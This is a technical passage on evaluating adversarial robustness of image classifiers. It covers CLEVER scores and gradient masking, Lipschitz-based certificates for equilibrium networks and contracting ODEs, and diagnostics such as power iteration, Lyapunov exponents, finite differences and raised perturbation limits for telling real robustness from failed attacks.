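1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the image, calculate the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest gradient length.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
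3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of $L$.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The statistical fit is meant to recover the true maximum even when no sample reaches it. Since the score does not depend on any attack, it seemed to avoid the problem of weak attacks making a model look robust.

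CLEVER's estimates are often reasonable on ordinary networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) found that they came close to the true smallest adversarial perturbation in networks small enough for an exact calculation. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant were on average about 1% below those of a method with guarantees. But for one network, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127 at one point in training and less than 4 at all others, and only the guaranteed method could show that the outlier was wrong.

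Jordan and Dimakis found larger errors. In networks that distinguish a handwritten 1 from a 7, CLEVER underestimated the constant $L$ by 37% on average, and on artificial data it overestimated $L$ by 28%. An estimate that is 37% too low makes the supposedly safe distance 59% too large. Weng and colleagues' own results also include distances that are too large. On 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, the Euclidean score for the image classifier Inception-v3 exceeded the size of an adversarial perturbation that an attack had already found. They report that the gap was fairly small in these cases, but a true lower bound would never exceed the size of a successful attack.

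### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the CLEVER score has the same weakness as the attacks it was supposed to replace. His example adds a staircase function in front of an undefended classifier to round each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The rounding hardly affects the classifier's labels, but the staircase's derivative is zero except at the jumps, and random samples almost never land on a jump. CLEVER therefore treats the model as constant and rates it as highly robust.

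CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow also described a version of the staircase function that satisfies this assumption by replacing the jumps with steep, narrow ramps. As the ramps become narrower, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one goes to zero. Numerical rounding can have the same effect without a staircase, for instance when saturated units give gradients of exactly zero, and this cannot be detected from the score. Goodfellow cautions against treating CLEVER's estimate of a bound as a guaranteed bound.

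Repeated contraction can produce such a staircase on its own. After many steps, the one-variable loop is almost flat at −1 and 1, with a steep ramp in between. To report a safe distance of 0.1 or less for the input 0.1, CLEVER needs an estimate of $L$ of at least 10. With 100 steps, the derivative exceeds 10 only in a strip about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ wide. If the samples come from a ball of radius 0.2, there is only about an 8% chance that any of the 512,000 lands in the strip. The score will be too high unless the statistical fit extrapolates far beyond the sampled gradients.

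Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied later that year, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that CLEVER uses the model's outputs before softmax, so saturated probabilities do not affect it, and that its random samples are likely to fall outside small regions where the gradient is masked. They also pointed out that the CLEVER score is meant for designers who know the whole model. Such a designer can handle a staircase with BPDA, which treats the rounding as the identity when calculating the gradient.

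Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. For the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without a defense, 0.102 when the defense reduced the number of color levels, and 0.115 when it compressed the image as a JPEG. Neither defense raised the score, and the researchers concluded that BPDA removes Goodfellow's concern.

BPDA with the identity works well for a known rounding step whose output stays close to its input, but not for every loop. The one-variable loop moves an input of 0.1 to 1, so the identity is a poor substitute for it. With BPDA, the gradient of the final state is 1 everywhere, and the margin is also about 1. CLEVER would then give a safe distance of about 1 for the input 0.1, which is ten times too large, and the same distance for the input 0.8. CLEVER's random samples would not help, since BPDA gives the same gradient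 at all of them.

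## When contraction gives real robustness

A looping defense can come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. The proof covers every such perturbation, including any that a gradient-based attack would miss. It compares how far the correct label's score is above the others with how quickly the scores can change as the image changes.

### The margin certificate

Let $f(x)$ be the vector of logits, the classifier's scores before softmax, and let $M(x)$ be the margin, here the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit. The earlier guarantee for a whole region used a limit on how fast the margin changes, but it is often easier to limit how fast all the logits change together. Suppose that changing the image by any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le R$ changes $f$ by at most $L\|\delta\|$ in Euclidean length.

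The gap between the logits of labels $y$ and $j$ is the dot product of $f$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|$. The label therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \min\left(\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},\ R\right)$$

With a margin of 2 and $L = 1$ everywhere, the image is safe up to a distance of 1.41. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, credit this kind of certificate to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018).

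Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers a stated radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The proof requires a guaranteed upper bound on $L$, which follows from the weights in most of the models below.

### Equal shrinking gains nothing

Dividing all logits by 100 divides both $M$ and $L$ by 100 and leaves the certificate unchanged. A loop that multiplies every difference by 0.9 at each step has the same effect if the readout is linear with no constant term. A small Lipschitz constant therefore indicates robustness only when the margin is large relative to it.

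The earlier classifier, with score $x + 10y$ and a clean image at (1, 0), shows where a gain in robustness can come from. It has only one score, so the safe distance is the score at the clean image divided by the length of its gradient.

| Effect of the loop | Score | Length of gradient | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| Multiplies $x$ and $y$ by 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
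| Multiplies only $y$ by 0.23 | 1 | 2.51 | 0.40 |
| Removes $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loop helps only if it compresses the directions an attacker would exploit more than the directions that separate the classes, as diffusion purifiers appear to do. Even then, if two images with different correct labels are a distance $d$ apart, their safe distances (how far each can be perturbed in any direction without being misclassified) cannot add up to more than $d$, whatever the classifier.

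### Monotone equilibrium networks

In a deep equilibrium model, $L$ is at most the spectral norm of the readout times the input-to-equilibrium bound derived earlier. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee that the equilibrium exists and is unique by restricting the weights:

$$z^* = \sigma(Wz^* + Ux + b), \qquad W = (1-m)I - A^{\top}A + B - B^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function with slope between 0 and 1, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are learned without constraints. The symmetric part of $I - W$ is always $mI + A^{\top}A$, whose eigenvalues are all at least $m$. For $m > 0$, this property is called strong monotonicity.

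Repeating the step can still diverge. The earlier loop $h_{k+1} = -2h_k + 3x$ satisfies the condition with $m = 3$, yet moves away from its fixed point. If each step instead adds two-thirds of the old state to one-third of the new one, the loop reaches the fixed point in one step. In general, a loop that satisfies the condition converges if its steps are damped enough.

Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) showed in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* that the equilibrium moves by at most $\|U\|/m$ times the length of the perturbation. In the example this is 3/3 = 1, which equals the true derivative. But a larger $m$ can shrink the response to all inputs equally, which does not improve the certificate. For instance, the equilibrium of $z^* = (1-m)z^* + ux$ is $ux/m$. The bound applies to the exact equilibrium, so the certificate must also account for the error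 from a solver that stops early.

Winston and Kolter measured accuracy on ordinary images. Their best network, with about a million parameters, reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10. One with 172,000 parameters reached 74.0%, compared with 55.3% for a neural ODE of the same size. Unrestricted equilibrium models with the same structure as another of their small networks diverged within the first few epochs (passes through the training data).

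### Choosing the bound before training

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer choose the Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ of the whole network in advance. With readout matrix $G$, the constant holds if some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries makes

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^{\top}\Lambda - \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(G^{\top}G + \Lambda UU^{\top}\Lambda\right)$$

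positive definite, which means that all its eigenvalues are positive. Larger input or readout weights leave less room for feedback through $W$. Revay and colleagues found a formula for $W$ that satisfies the condition automatically, so ordinary training can adjust the remaining parameters freely.

Capping the Lipschitz constant $L$ can improve robustness, even though shrinking the margins and $L$ by the same factor does not. Cross-entropy falls as the margins grow, but a network with a fixed $L$ cannot enlarge its margins by scaling up its logits. To lower the loss, training has to concentrate the network's limited sensitivity in directions that separate the classes.

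Revay and colleagues tested this on MNIST. The table gives the error rate without an attack and with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5 or 10. It also gives the greatest sensitivity they observed, a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Equilibrium network | Observed sensitivity | Error, no attack | Error, length 5 | Error, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |
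| Monotone | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 0.87 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 0.37 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.18 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |

Lowering $\gamma$ from 5 to 1 reduced clean accuracy by about half a percentage point and cut the error at length 5 by more than half. Rescaling the logits alone would not have changed any labels, so training must have changed the function in a more useful way. Clean accuracy fell faster when $\gamma$ was lowered below 1.

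The error rates under attack are weak evidence because the attack was a single-step Euclidean version of the fast gradient sign method. The unrestricted network was about 30 times as sensitive as the monotone one at the worst point found, yet it made fewer errors under attack, so either its worst point was unusual or the attack missed many adversarial examples. The proven values of $\gamma$ do not depend on the attack, but the results do not include the number of images with margins large enough for a certificate.

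On SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, a convolutional network with $\gamma = 2$ had a clean error of 22.75%, versus 19.5% for a monotone network. At length 10, its error was 56%, compared with 72% for the monotone network.

### Contracting neural ODEs

The same condition gives a neural ODE with a proof of contraction:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -v + W\sigma(v) + Ux + b$$

Revay and colleagues prove that any two solutions of their ODE with the same input converge exponentially in some fixed weighted norm, and that the point they converge to gives the equilibrium network's output. Unlike SODEF's ODE, theirs receives the image as input at every moment, so contraction does not erase the effect of changing the image.

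Suppose solutions with the same input approach each other at rate $c$. If two solutions start from the same state but their images differ by $\delta$, their distance in the weighted norm after time $T$ is at most

$$\frac{1 - e^{-cT}}{c}\,\|U\delta\|$$

This limit rises with time and levels off at $\|U\delta\|/c$.

### Contraction in the maximum norm

Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited in the maximum norm. Converting a Euclidean bound to that norm is wasteful because it multiplies the Lipschitz constant by about 55, the square root of the 3,072 pixel values.

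Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, avoid this by working in the maximum norm from the start. In the simplest version, their condition on the state weights $W$ is that every row satisfies

$$w_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |w_{ij}| < 1$$

The diagonal entry counts with its sign, so strong negative self-feedback can make up for large connections to other units. A row with −3 on the diagonal and other entries whose absolute values add up to 2 gives −1 and passes. It would fail the older requirement that the absolute values in each row add up to less than 1. If no logit can change by more than $L_\infty\varepsilon$, the correct logit can fall and a rival can rise by at most that much, so the image is safe if $2L_\infty\varepsilon$ is less than the margin.

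With 100 hidden units, their network reached 97.72% on MNIST, compared with 97.62% for a monotone network and 97.21% for one that met the older requirement. Adding the Lipschitz bound to the training loss with a small weight lowered the bound by about two orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, their single-layer convolutional networks kept more accuracy than a monotone network under PGD and had better certificates. The certificates were better partly because they converted the monotone network's bound from the Euclidean norm. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) found such converted bounds rather crude compared with bounds calculated directly.

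Later methods compute more than a single constant. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) also computes sets that enclose every output the attacker can reach. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* obtains tighter certificates by analyzing the classes relative to each other, because a change that raises two logits equally does not affect which is larger.

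### Certified accuracy and its cost

Havens and colleagues report certified accuracy for equilibrium networks with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1. They first trained feed-forward networks with the same constant, converted them into exactly equivalent equilibrium networks, and trained those for another 40 epochs. On MNIST, they started from a monotone network instead.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.42 | Radius 1 |
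|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, monotone | 88.6% | 88.6% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, equilibrium, from monotone | 92.7% | 92.7% | 88.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, feed-forward | 65.4% | 55.5% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, equilibrium, from random weights | 45.1% | 36.1% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, equilibrium, from feed-forward | 65.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100, equilibrium, from feed-forward | 40.3% | 29.1% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

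These guarantees hold, but only for small changes. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 0.14 allows a change of only 0.65/255 per value. A radius of 1 allows 4.6/255, well below the usual limit of 8/255.

The loop also contributes little. On CIFAR-10, turning the feed-forward network into an equilibrium network added 0.7 to 1.7 points of certified accuracy, and the extra training may account for some of that. Most of the protection comes from the limit on the Lipschitz constant, which a network without a loop can satisfy too.

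Limiting sensitivity to the image comes with much lower clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network in the table reaches 65.5%, compared with 89.0% for Winston and Kolter's best monotone network, which had no such limit. Havens and colleagues used small networks to keep the computation manageable, so the constraint is not the only cause of the gap. A loose bound can lower accuracy further because training has to satisfy the bound even when the true Lipschitz constant is much lower. This may be one reason the monotone network reached only 88.6% on MNIST, while Revay and colleagues' network with $\gamma = 1$ reached 97.6%.

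*CerDEQ* reports 35.28% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. It bounds the outputs by passing bounds on the input through the equilibrium equation, instead of relying on one contraction constant.

Some newer work focuses more on the stability of the equilibrium than on attacks. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* limits the Lipschitz constant with respect to the hidden state and leaves input processing out of the calculation. This guarantees convergence but does not limit how far an attacker can move the equilibrium.

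*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) considers monotone networks with weights stored at lower precision. If rounding changes $W$ by a matrix $E$ with spectral norm below $m$, the network is still strongly monotone with parameter at least $m - \|E\|$. The sensitivity bound rises from $\|U\|/m$ to $\|U\|/(m - \|E\|)$, assuming $U$ is unchanged. With $m = 1$ and $\|E\| = 0.2$, certified distances based on this bound shrink by 20% if the margins stay the same. A certificate therefore has to be computed from the deployed model's weights.

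### Training for small input gradients

Training can also reduce a model's sensitivity without certifying its robustness. To first order, changing each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) trains only on unaltered images, with a penalty proportional to this bound added to the cross-entropy loss.

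Their main model was a Swin Transformer, an attention-based image classifier, which they trained on ImageNet starting from ordinary pretrained weights. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

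The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 and took about 63% of the computing time per batch. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 7 points. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

The result depends on smooth activation functions. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLU reached only 6.82% robust accuracy and 16.94% clean accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised these figures to 30.00% and 60.34%. Under adversarial training, the same change raised robust accuracy by only about one point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that training on the penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself, which changes abruptly at ReLU's kink. They also needed an adaptive optimizer and a small initial learning rate.

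They checked for gradient masking in several ways. Doubling the iterations of every AutoAttack component except Square Attack raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding other attacks raised it by 0.08 points. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained model left 63.59% accuracy, so they were weaker than direct attacks. Accuracy also fell toward zero as the perturbation limit grew. These results are much stronger evidence of real robustness than a small gradient alone.

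On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small ResNet reached 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The 42.05% baseline is weak, since the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Yang and colleagues' comparison reached 48.51% under AutoAttack.

The gradient's direction matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in the image, without penalizing the gradients' size. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0% to 35.02%.

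### Suppressing growth early in a loop

Kuehn and Wöhrer apply a similar idea inside a loop by penalizing large Lyapunov exponents over the whole run, as described earlier. The penalty had much the same result as equal shrinking and hardly moved the decision boundary.

Penalizing only the early part of the run gave a different result. The first neural ODE runs for 10 units of time, and the penalty applied to the first 2. In this phase, the loop straightens the curved boundary between the two crescents of points, which a linear readout cannot do. The penalty removed part of the ridge of high exponents and widened the strip in which the model was unsure of the label, but the model still separated the two classes. The second network gave a similar result with a penalty on the first 6 units of time.

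The conclusion that the penalty improves adversarial robustness is supported only by plots of the exponents and predictions, with no reported accuracy under attack. A wider strip of uncertain predictions around the decision boundary reduces confident mistakes there and could help a system flag doubtful inputs, but it does not by itself move the boundary farther from the data.

### Training compared with extra iterations

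Training with a gradient penalty can move the decision boundary, because every update changes the weights. The model must also keep its classes apart, so it cannot lower its sensitivity in all directions without losing accuracy. Running a trained loop for more iterations involves no such trade-off, since this can shrink the gradient inside each basin without moving the basin's edge.

Curvature helps distinguish the two cases. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues divided the spectral norm of the loss's second-derivative matrix by the length of its gradient. This ratio does not change if the loss is multiplied by a constant. It averaged about 10,000 after ordinary training, with very wide variation between images, and about 2 after training with the penalty, so the penalty made the loss straighter around the images as well as flatter. In the earlier one-variable loop with $T(x) = 1.25x - 0.25x^3$,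 extra steps raise the ratio. At the input 0.1, the corresponding ratio for the final state is 0.12 after one step and 14 after 10, and it levels off near 41 while the gradient continues to shrink toward zero.

A penalty on the loss gradient also has a loophole. With two classes and a logit gap $s$ in favor of the correct label, the loss gradient has length

$$\frac{\|\nabla s\|}{1 + e^{s}}$$

On a correctly classified image with $s = 1$, multiplying all logits by 10 makes this gradient about 600 times smaller without moving the decision boundary. On a misclassified image with $s = -1$, the same change makes the gradient about 14 times larger, so having many difficult images in the dataset discourages a network from shrinking its gradients this way, though it can still do so on easy images. In an ordinary ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested, a 10-step PGD attack failed on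 0.25% of images. The average gradient norm was 0.03 on these images and about 3,000 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so even the images with tiny gradients were not robustly classified.

Even when training succeeds, it controls the gradient only at the training images and, to some extent, at similar ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient grew between clean images and adversarial ones in both robust models, and that it grew faster in the model trained with the penalty than in the adversarially trained one. None of their networks was a looping defense. In a start-only loop, training could satisfy the same penalty by strengthening the contraction within each basin, which would bring back the original problem.

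## Diagnostics that separate robustness from a failed attack

An attack on a looping defense can fail because the loop removes the attacker's change to the input or because it makes the gradient unreliable. To find out which, evaluators can measure what the loop does to small changes, then alter the attack in ways that have predictable effects if the gradient is reliable. Measurements on a randomized defense need the same noise in every run, as in Liu and Wei's fixed-noise test, because varying noise can hide the effect of a small change.

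### Gradient norms inside the loop

Backpropagation starts with $g_K = \nabla\ell(h_K)$ and works backward:

$$g_k = J_k^{\top} g_{k+1}, \qquad k = K-1, \dots, 0$$

A program can record the length of each $g_k$ during the backward pass with almost no extra computation. If the loop shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, the natural logarithm of the length falls linearly, by 0.105 per step for a factor of 0.9. A sudden drop suggests a saturated layer or rounding. If $g_K$ is already close to zero, the problem is in the readout or the loss, as in the ballot classifiers.

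These lengths describe only one vector. Suppose the step is $F(x, y) = (x, 0.5y)$ and the readout uses only $y$. The gradient halves at every step, even though the loop leaves $x$ unchanged. In an input-injected loop, the gradient with respect to early states should vanish even when the input gradient does not, so the program should also record the accumulated input gradient. Measuring only at the clean image can miss narrow regions of high sensitivity near the decision boundary, so repeating the measurement along the path of an attack helps.

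### The largest singular value of the whole loop

The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the total Jacobian $M_K$ is the most the loop can stretch any small change to the image. Calculating the full matrix for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 backward passes. Power iteration finds $\sigma_1$ without it:

1. Choose a random vector $v$ of length 1 with the same shape as the image.
2. Calculate $u = M_K v$. The length of $u$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_1$.
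3. Calculate $M_K^{\top}u$ and divide it by its length to get the next $v$.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Step 2 is a Jacobian-vector product, which automatic differentiation can calculate while running the loop forward. Step 3 is an ordinary backward pass that starts from $u$ instead of the loss gradient. Each round takes a few times as much compute as running the defense once. In *DiffAttack*, a gradient through 1,000 diffusion steps took 86 seconds, so the backward passes alone for 20 rounds on such a purifier would take about half an hour.

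Each round multiplies the weight of the second direction, relative to the first, by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. If the second singular value is 90% of the first, 20 rounds reduce this relative weight to about 1.5% of its initial value. Loops that align gradients strongly have a much smaller ratio, so one or two rounds are enough.

Apart from rounding, the estimate of $\sigma_1$ never exceeds the true value. A result of 5 therefore proves that the loop can enlarge some small change fivefold, but a result of 0.01 could mean that the iteration has not converged. If $\sigma_1$ is large and the input gradient is tiny, some small changes survive the loop but barely affect the current loss, so an attack with another loss may work. If both are tiny, the loop shrinks all very small changes to this image, but a larger change may still reach another basin.

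### The leading Lyapunov exponents

The gap between the first few exponents shows how strongly the loop turns the gradient. Computing the exponents by multiplying all the step Jacobians and taking the singular values of the product is impractical for ImageNet images. At 224 × 224 pixels, each Jacobian has about 23 billion entries and takes up 91 gigabytes in float32.

Rounding makes the method fail even for small matrices. The product becomes increasingly ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value becomes much larger than its smallest (*Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning*, 2020), and the tracked directions all turn toward the dominant one (*Fading memory as inductive bias in residual recurrent networks*, 2023). For example, after 30 steps with the earlier matrix, which has 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, the product's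 singular values are 0.04 and $9 \times 10^{-10}$. Float32 rounding errors in the product are around $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so they hide the second value.

Repeated QR factorization avoids this. It writes a matrix as $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal. The procedure for the first $m$ exponents is:

1. Choose $m$ random perpendicular vectors of length 1.
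2. Multiply each by the Jacobian of the current step.
3. Factor the result into $QR$, and add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of $R$ (ignoring its sign) to a running total.
4. Continue to the next step with the columns of $Q$.
5. After the last step, divide the totals by $K$.

For the matrix above, the diagonal entries of $R$ soon settle at 0.9 and 0.5, which float32 handles easily.

Engelken gives the number of operations per step as proportional to $N^2m$ for the multiplication and $Nm^2$ for the factorization, where $N$ is the number of state variables and $m$ is the number of exponents. For ten exponents on CIFAR-10, that is about 94 million operations for the multiplication and 0.3 million for the factorization. With a large network, ten Jacobian-vector products per step replace the matrix multiplication and account for nearly all the computation. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent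 neural networks* (2020) adds that the factorization is needed only often enough to keep the tracked vectors well-conditioned.

Researchers developed these procedures to study long-run behavior, so evaluators need to adapt them to test a defense. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) runs the network for a warm-up period before adding up the logarithms. In a start-only loop, this would skip the first steps, where the loop may briefly amplify an attack. Vogt and colleagues averaged the exponents over ten input sequences of 100 steps each. Averaging over images could hide the few for which the loop amplifies perturbations.

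In short loops, the result also depends on the starting vectors. The earlier matrix $B$ has exponents of 0.366 and −0.576 after 10 steps, but starting the procedure from the coordinate axes gives −0.105 for both and misses the growth. Random vectors usually avoid this extreme error. But in 3,072 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the most stretched direction, which can lower the first exponent by about $4/K$, or 0.4 for 10 steps and 0.02 for 200. Power iteration on the whole loop avoids this problem.

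### Finite differences

Finite differences check whether the automatic gradient matches the function that the defense computes. For a random direction $v$ of length 1 and a small step $s$, the two sides of this formula should agree:

$$\frac{L(x+sv) - L(x-sv)}{2s} \approx v^{\top}\nabla_x L$$

Checking a gradient against finite differences takes two runs of the defense per direction, or 6,144 runs to check every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. The test would quickly expose the error in the earlier loop $h_{k+1} = -2h_k + 3x$, where the true slope after eight steps is −255 but the implicit formula gives 1. A gradient from BPDA usually fails the test because BPDA deliberately replaces the true derivative with an approximation.

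Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, used a similar test on networks whose layers are short input-injected loops. Each layer repeatedly adjusts a sparse code, a description of its input that uses only a few learned patterns. The researchers compared automatic gradients with one-sided differences, $(f(x+s) - f(x))/s$, at ten depths from 3 to 50 layers. The relative difference stayed between 0.0006 and 0.0015 and did not grow with depth. This is a good way to test loops because an error that accumulates from layer to layer would show up as a trend across depths.

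Hou and colleagues report neither the step size nor the numerical precision, and both matter. The error of a one-sided difference is roughly

$$\frac{s}{2}|f''| + \frac{2r|f|}{s}$$

where $r$ is the relative rounding error. A large step makes the first term large because the function curves, and a small step makes the second large because of rounding. In float32, with $f$ and $f''$ near 1, the best step is about 0.0005 and the error is also about 0.0005. The differences that Hou and colleagues found are not much larger, so the test itself may have caused much of them.

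A vanished gradient is much harder to check. With a step of 0.0005, rounding alone contributes an error of about 0.0002, far larger than a true slope of $10^{-6}$. Float64 and two-sided differences help, as does trying steps from about 0.1 down to $10^{-8}$ and trusting the estimate only where it stays constant over a range of step sizes.

Even a correct gradient can be useless to an attack. The slope of the earlier function $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ varies between 0 and 2, and a finite difference with a tiny step confirms its value at any given point. A finite difference over 8/255, the size of a typical attack, always gives a slope within about 0.06 of 1. If tiny and attack-sized steps give slopes as different as these can be, the gradient describes details too fine to guide the attack.

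### Number of steps, precision and solver tolerance

Changing the number of steps is more informative when the attack and the defense use different numbers. *Keep It Real* did this for a defense that compresses and decompresses ImageNet images with JPEG 50 times before classification. The attack computed its gradients using a smooth approximation of JPEG. Clean accuracy was 69.92%, and the perturbation limit was 8/255.

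| Compressions in the attack's gradient | Accuracy with 50 compressions in the defense |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.92% |
| 25 | 65.74% |
| 10 | 58.76% |
| 5 | 43.56% |
| 1 | 7.10% |

A single compression with a matching attack left 5.50% accuracy, so the other 49 compressions added almost no robustness. The longer attacks were weak for reasons that had little to do with the defense they faced. Perturbations calculated through 25 compressions lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 80.64% on clean images to 78.94%. The experiment does not show whether the gradient vanished or the errors of the smooth approximation accumulated.

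The effect of numerical precision is easy to test by running the forward and backward passes in float64 and comparing the result with the usual gradient. Let $g$ be the float64 gradient and $\hat g$ the float32 one. A useful summary is

$$a = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

This is the share of the possible first-order gain achieved by a sign step with the float32 gradient. A value near 1 means that rounding is harmless, a value near 0 means that the signs are no better than guesses, and a negative value means that the step lowers the loss. Float64 doubles memory use and is much slower on many graphics cards, so the check has to be limited to a few dozen images. The same formula can compare adjoint gradients with direct ones, which is the difference that mattered for SODEF.

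Tightening a solver's tolerance changes both the gradient and the defense. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can calculate perturbations with the tight tolerance and test them on the defense with its original settings. If they work better than the original attack, solver error had weakened the gradient, as Huang and colleagues concluded for SONet. In an equilibrium model, the evaluator should also record how much one more application of $F$ changes the final state.

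### Raising the perturbation limit

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients beats one that has them.
- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- Raising the limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

They caution that these signs may not cover every case.

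When the perturbation limit is raised to 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray. A deterministic classifier gives that picture one label, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a perfect attack would leave at most 10% accuracy. Any higher accuracy means the attack failed on some images.

*Keep It Real* raised the limit against two learned image compressors, Hyperprior and CRDR, again on ImageNet, using PGD with 400 steps. Hyperprior reconstructs images with as little error as possible. CRDR has a setting that adds realistic detail, and the table uses that setting.

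| Perturbation limit | Accuracy with Hyperprior | Accuracy with CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.20% | 62.02% |
| 2/255 | 79.06% | 36.92% |
| 4/255 | 78.92% | 19.22% |
| 8/255 | 79.18% | 6.46% |
| 16/255 | 77.84% | 1.30% |

The attack barely affected Hyperprior at any limit, while CRDR's accuracy fell almost to zero. *Keep It Real* concludes that CRDR's remaining accuracy at small limits reflects real robustness. This does not follow, since an attack that succeeds with large changes can still fail to find small ones that would work.

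The defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere, for example, adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Attacks against it with no limit on perturbation size worked well enough to turn a blank image into one with recognizable features of the target class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) nonetheless found severe gradient masking when perturbations were limited to 8/255.

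The number of attack steps needs the same kind of test. At 4/255, CRDR kept 36.10% accuracy after 10 PGD steps, 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Accuracy was almost twice as high after 10 steps as after 400, and it had nearly leveled off by 400.

### Random gradients and other attacks

*Keep It Real* also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector. At 16/255, this attack left 76.58% accuracy, slightly less than the 77.84% left by the real gradient, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. The test takes no more compute than an ordinary attack, but it detects only extreme cases, since an attack can use a gradient much better than noise and still miss most adversarial examples.

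Other attacks then showed how vulnerable Hyperprior is. The next table compares four attacks at 4/255. The last one takes its gradient from a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the compressor.

| Source of the gradient | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor and classifier | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| Classifier alone | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| Identity in place of the compressor's derivative | 10.94% | 56.36% |
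| U-Net in place of the compressor's derivative | 0.98% | 47.62% |

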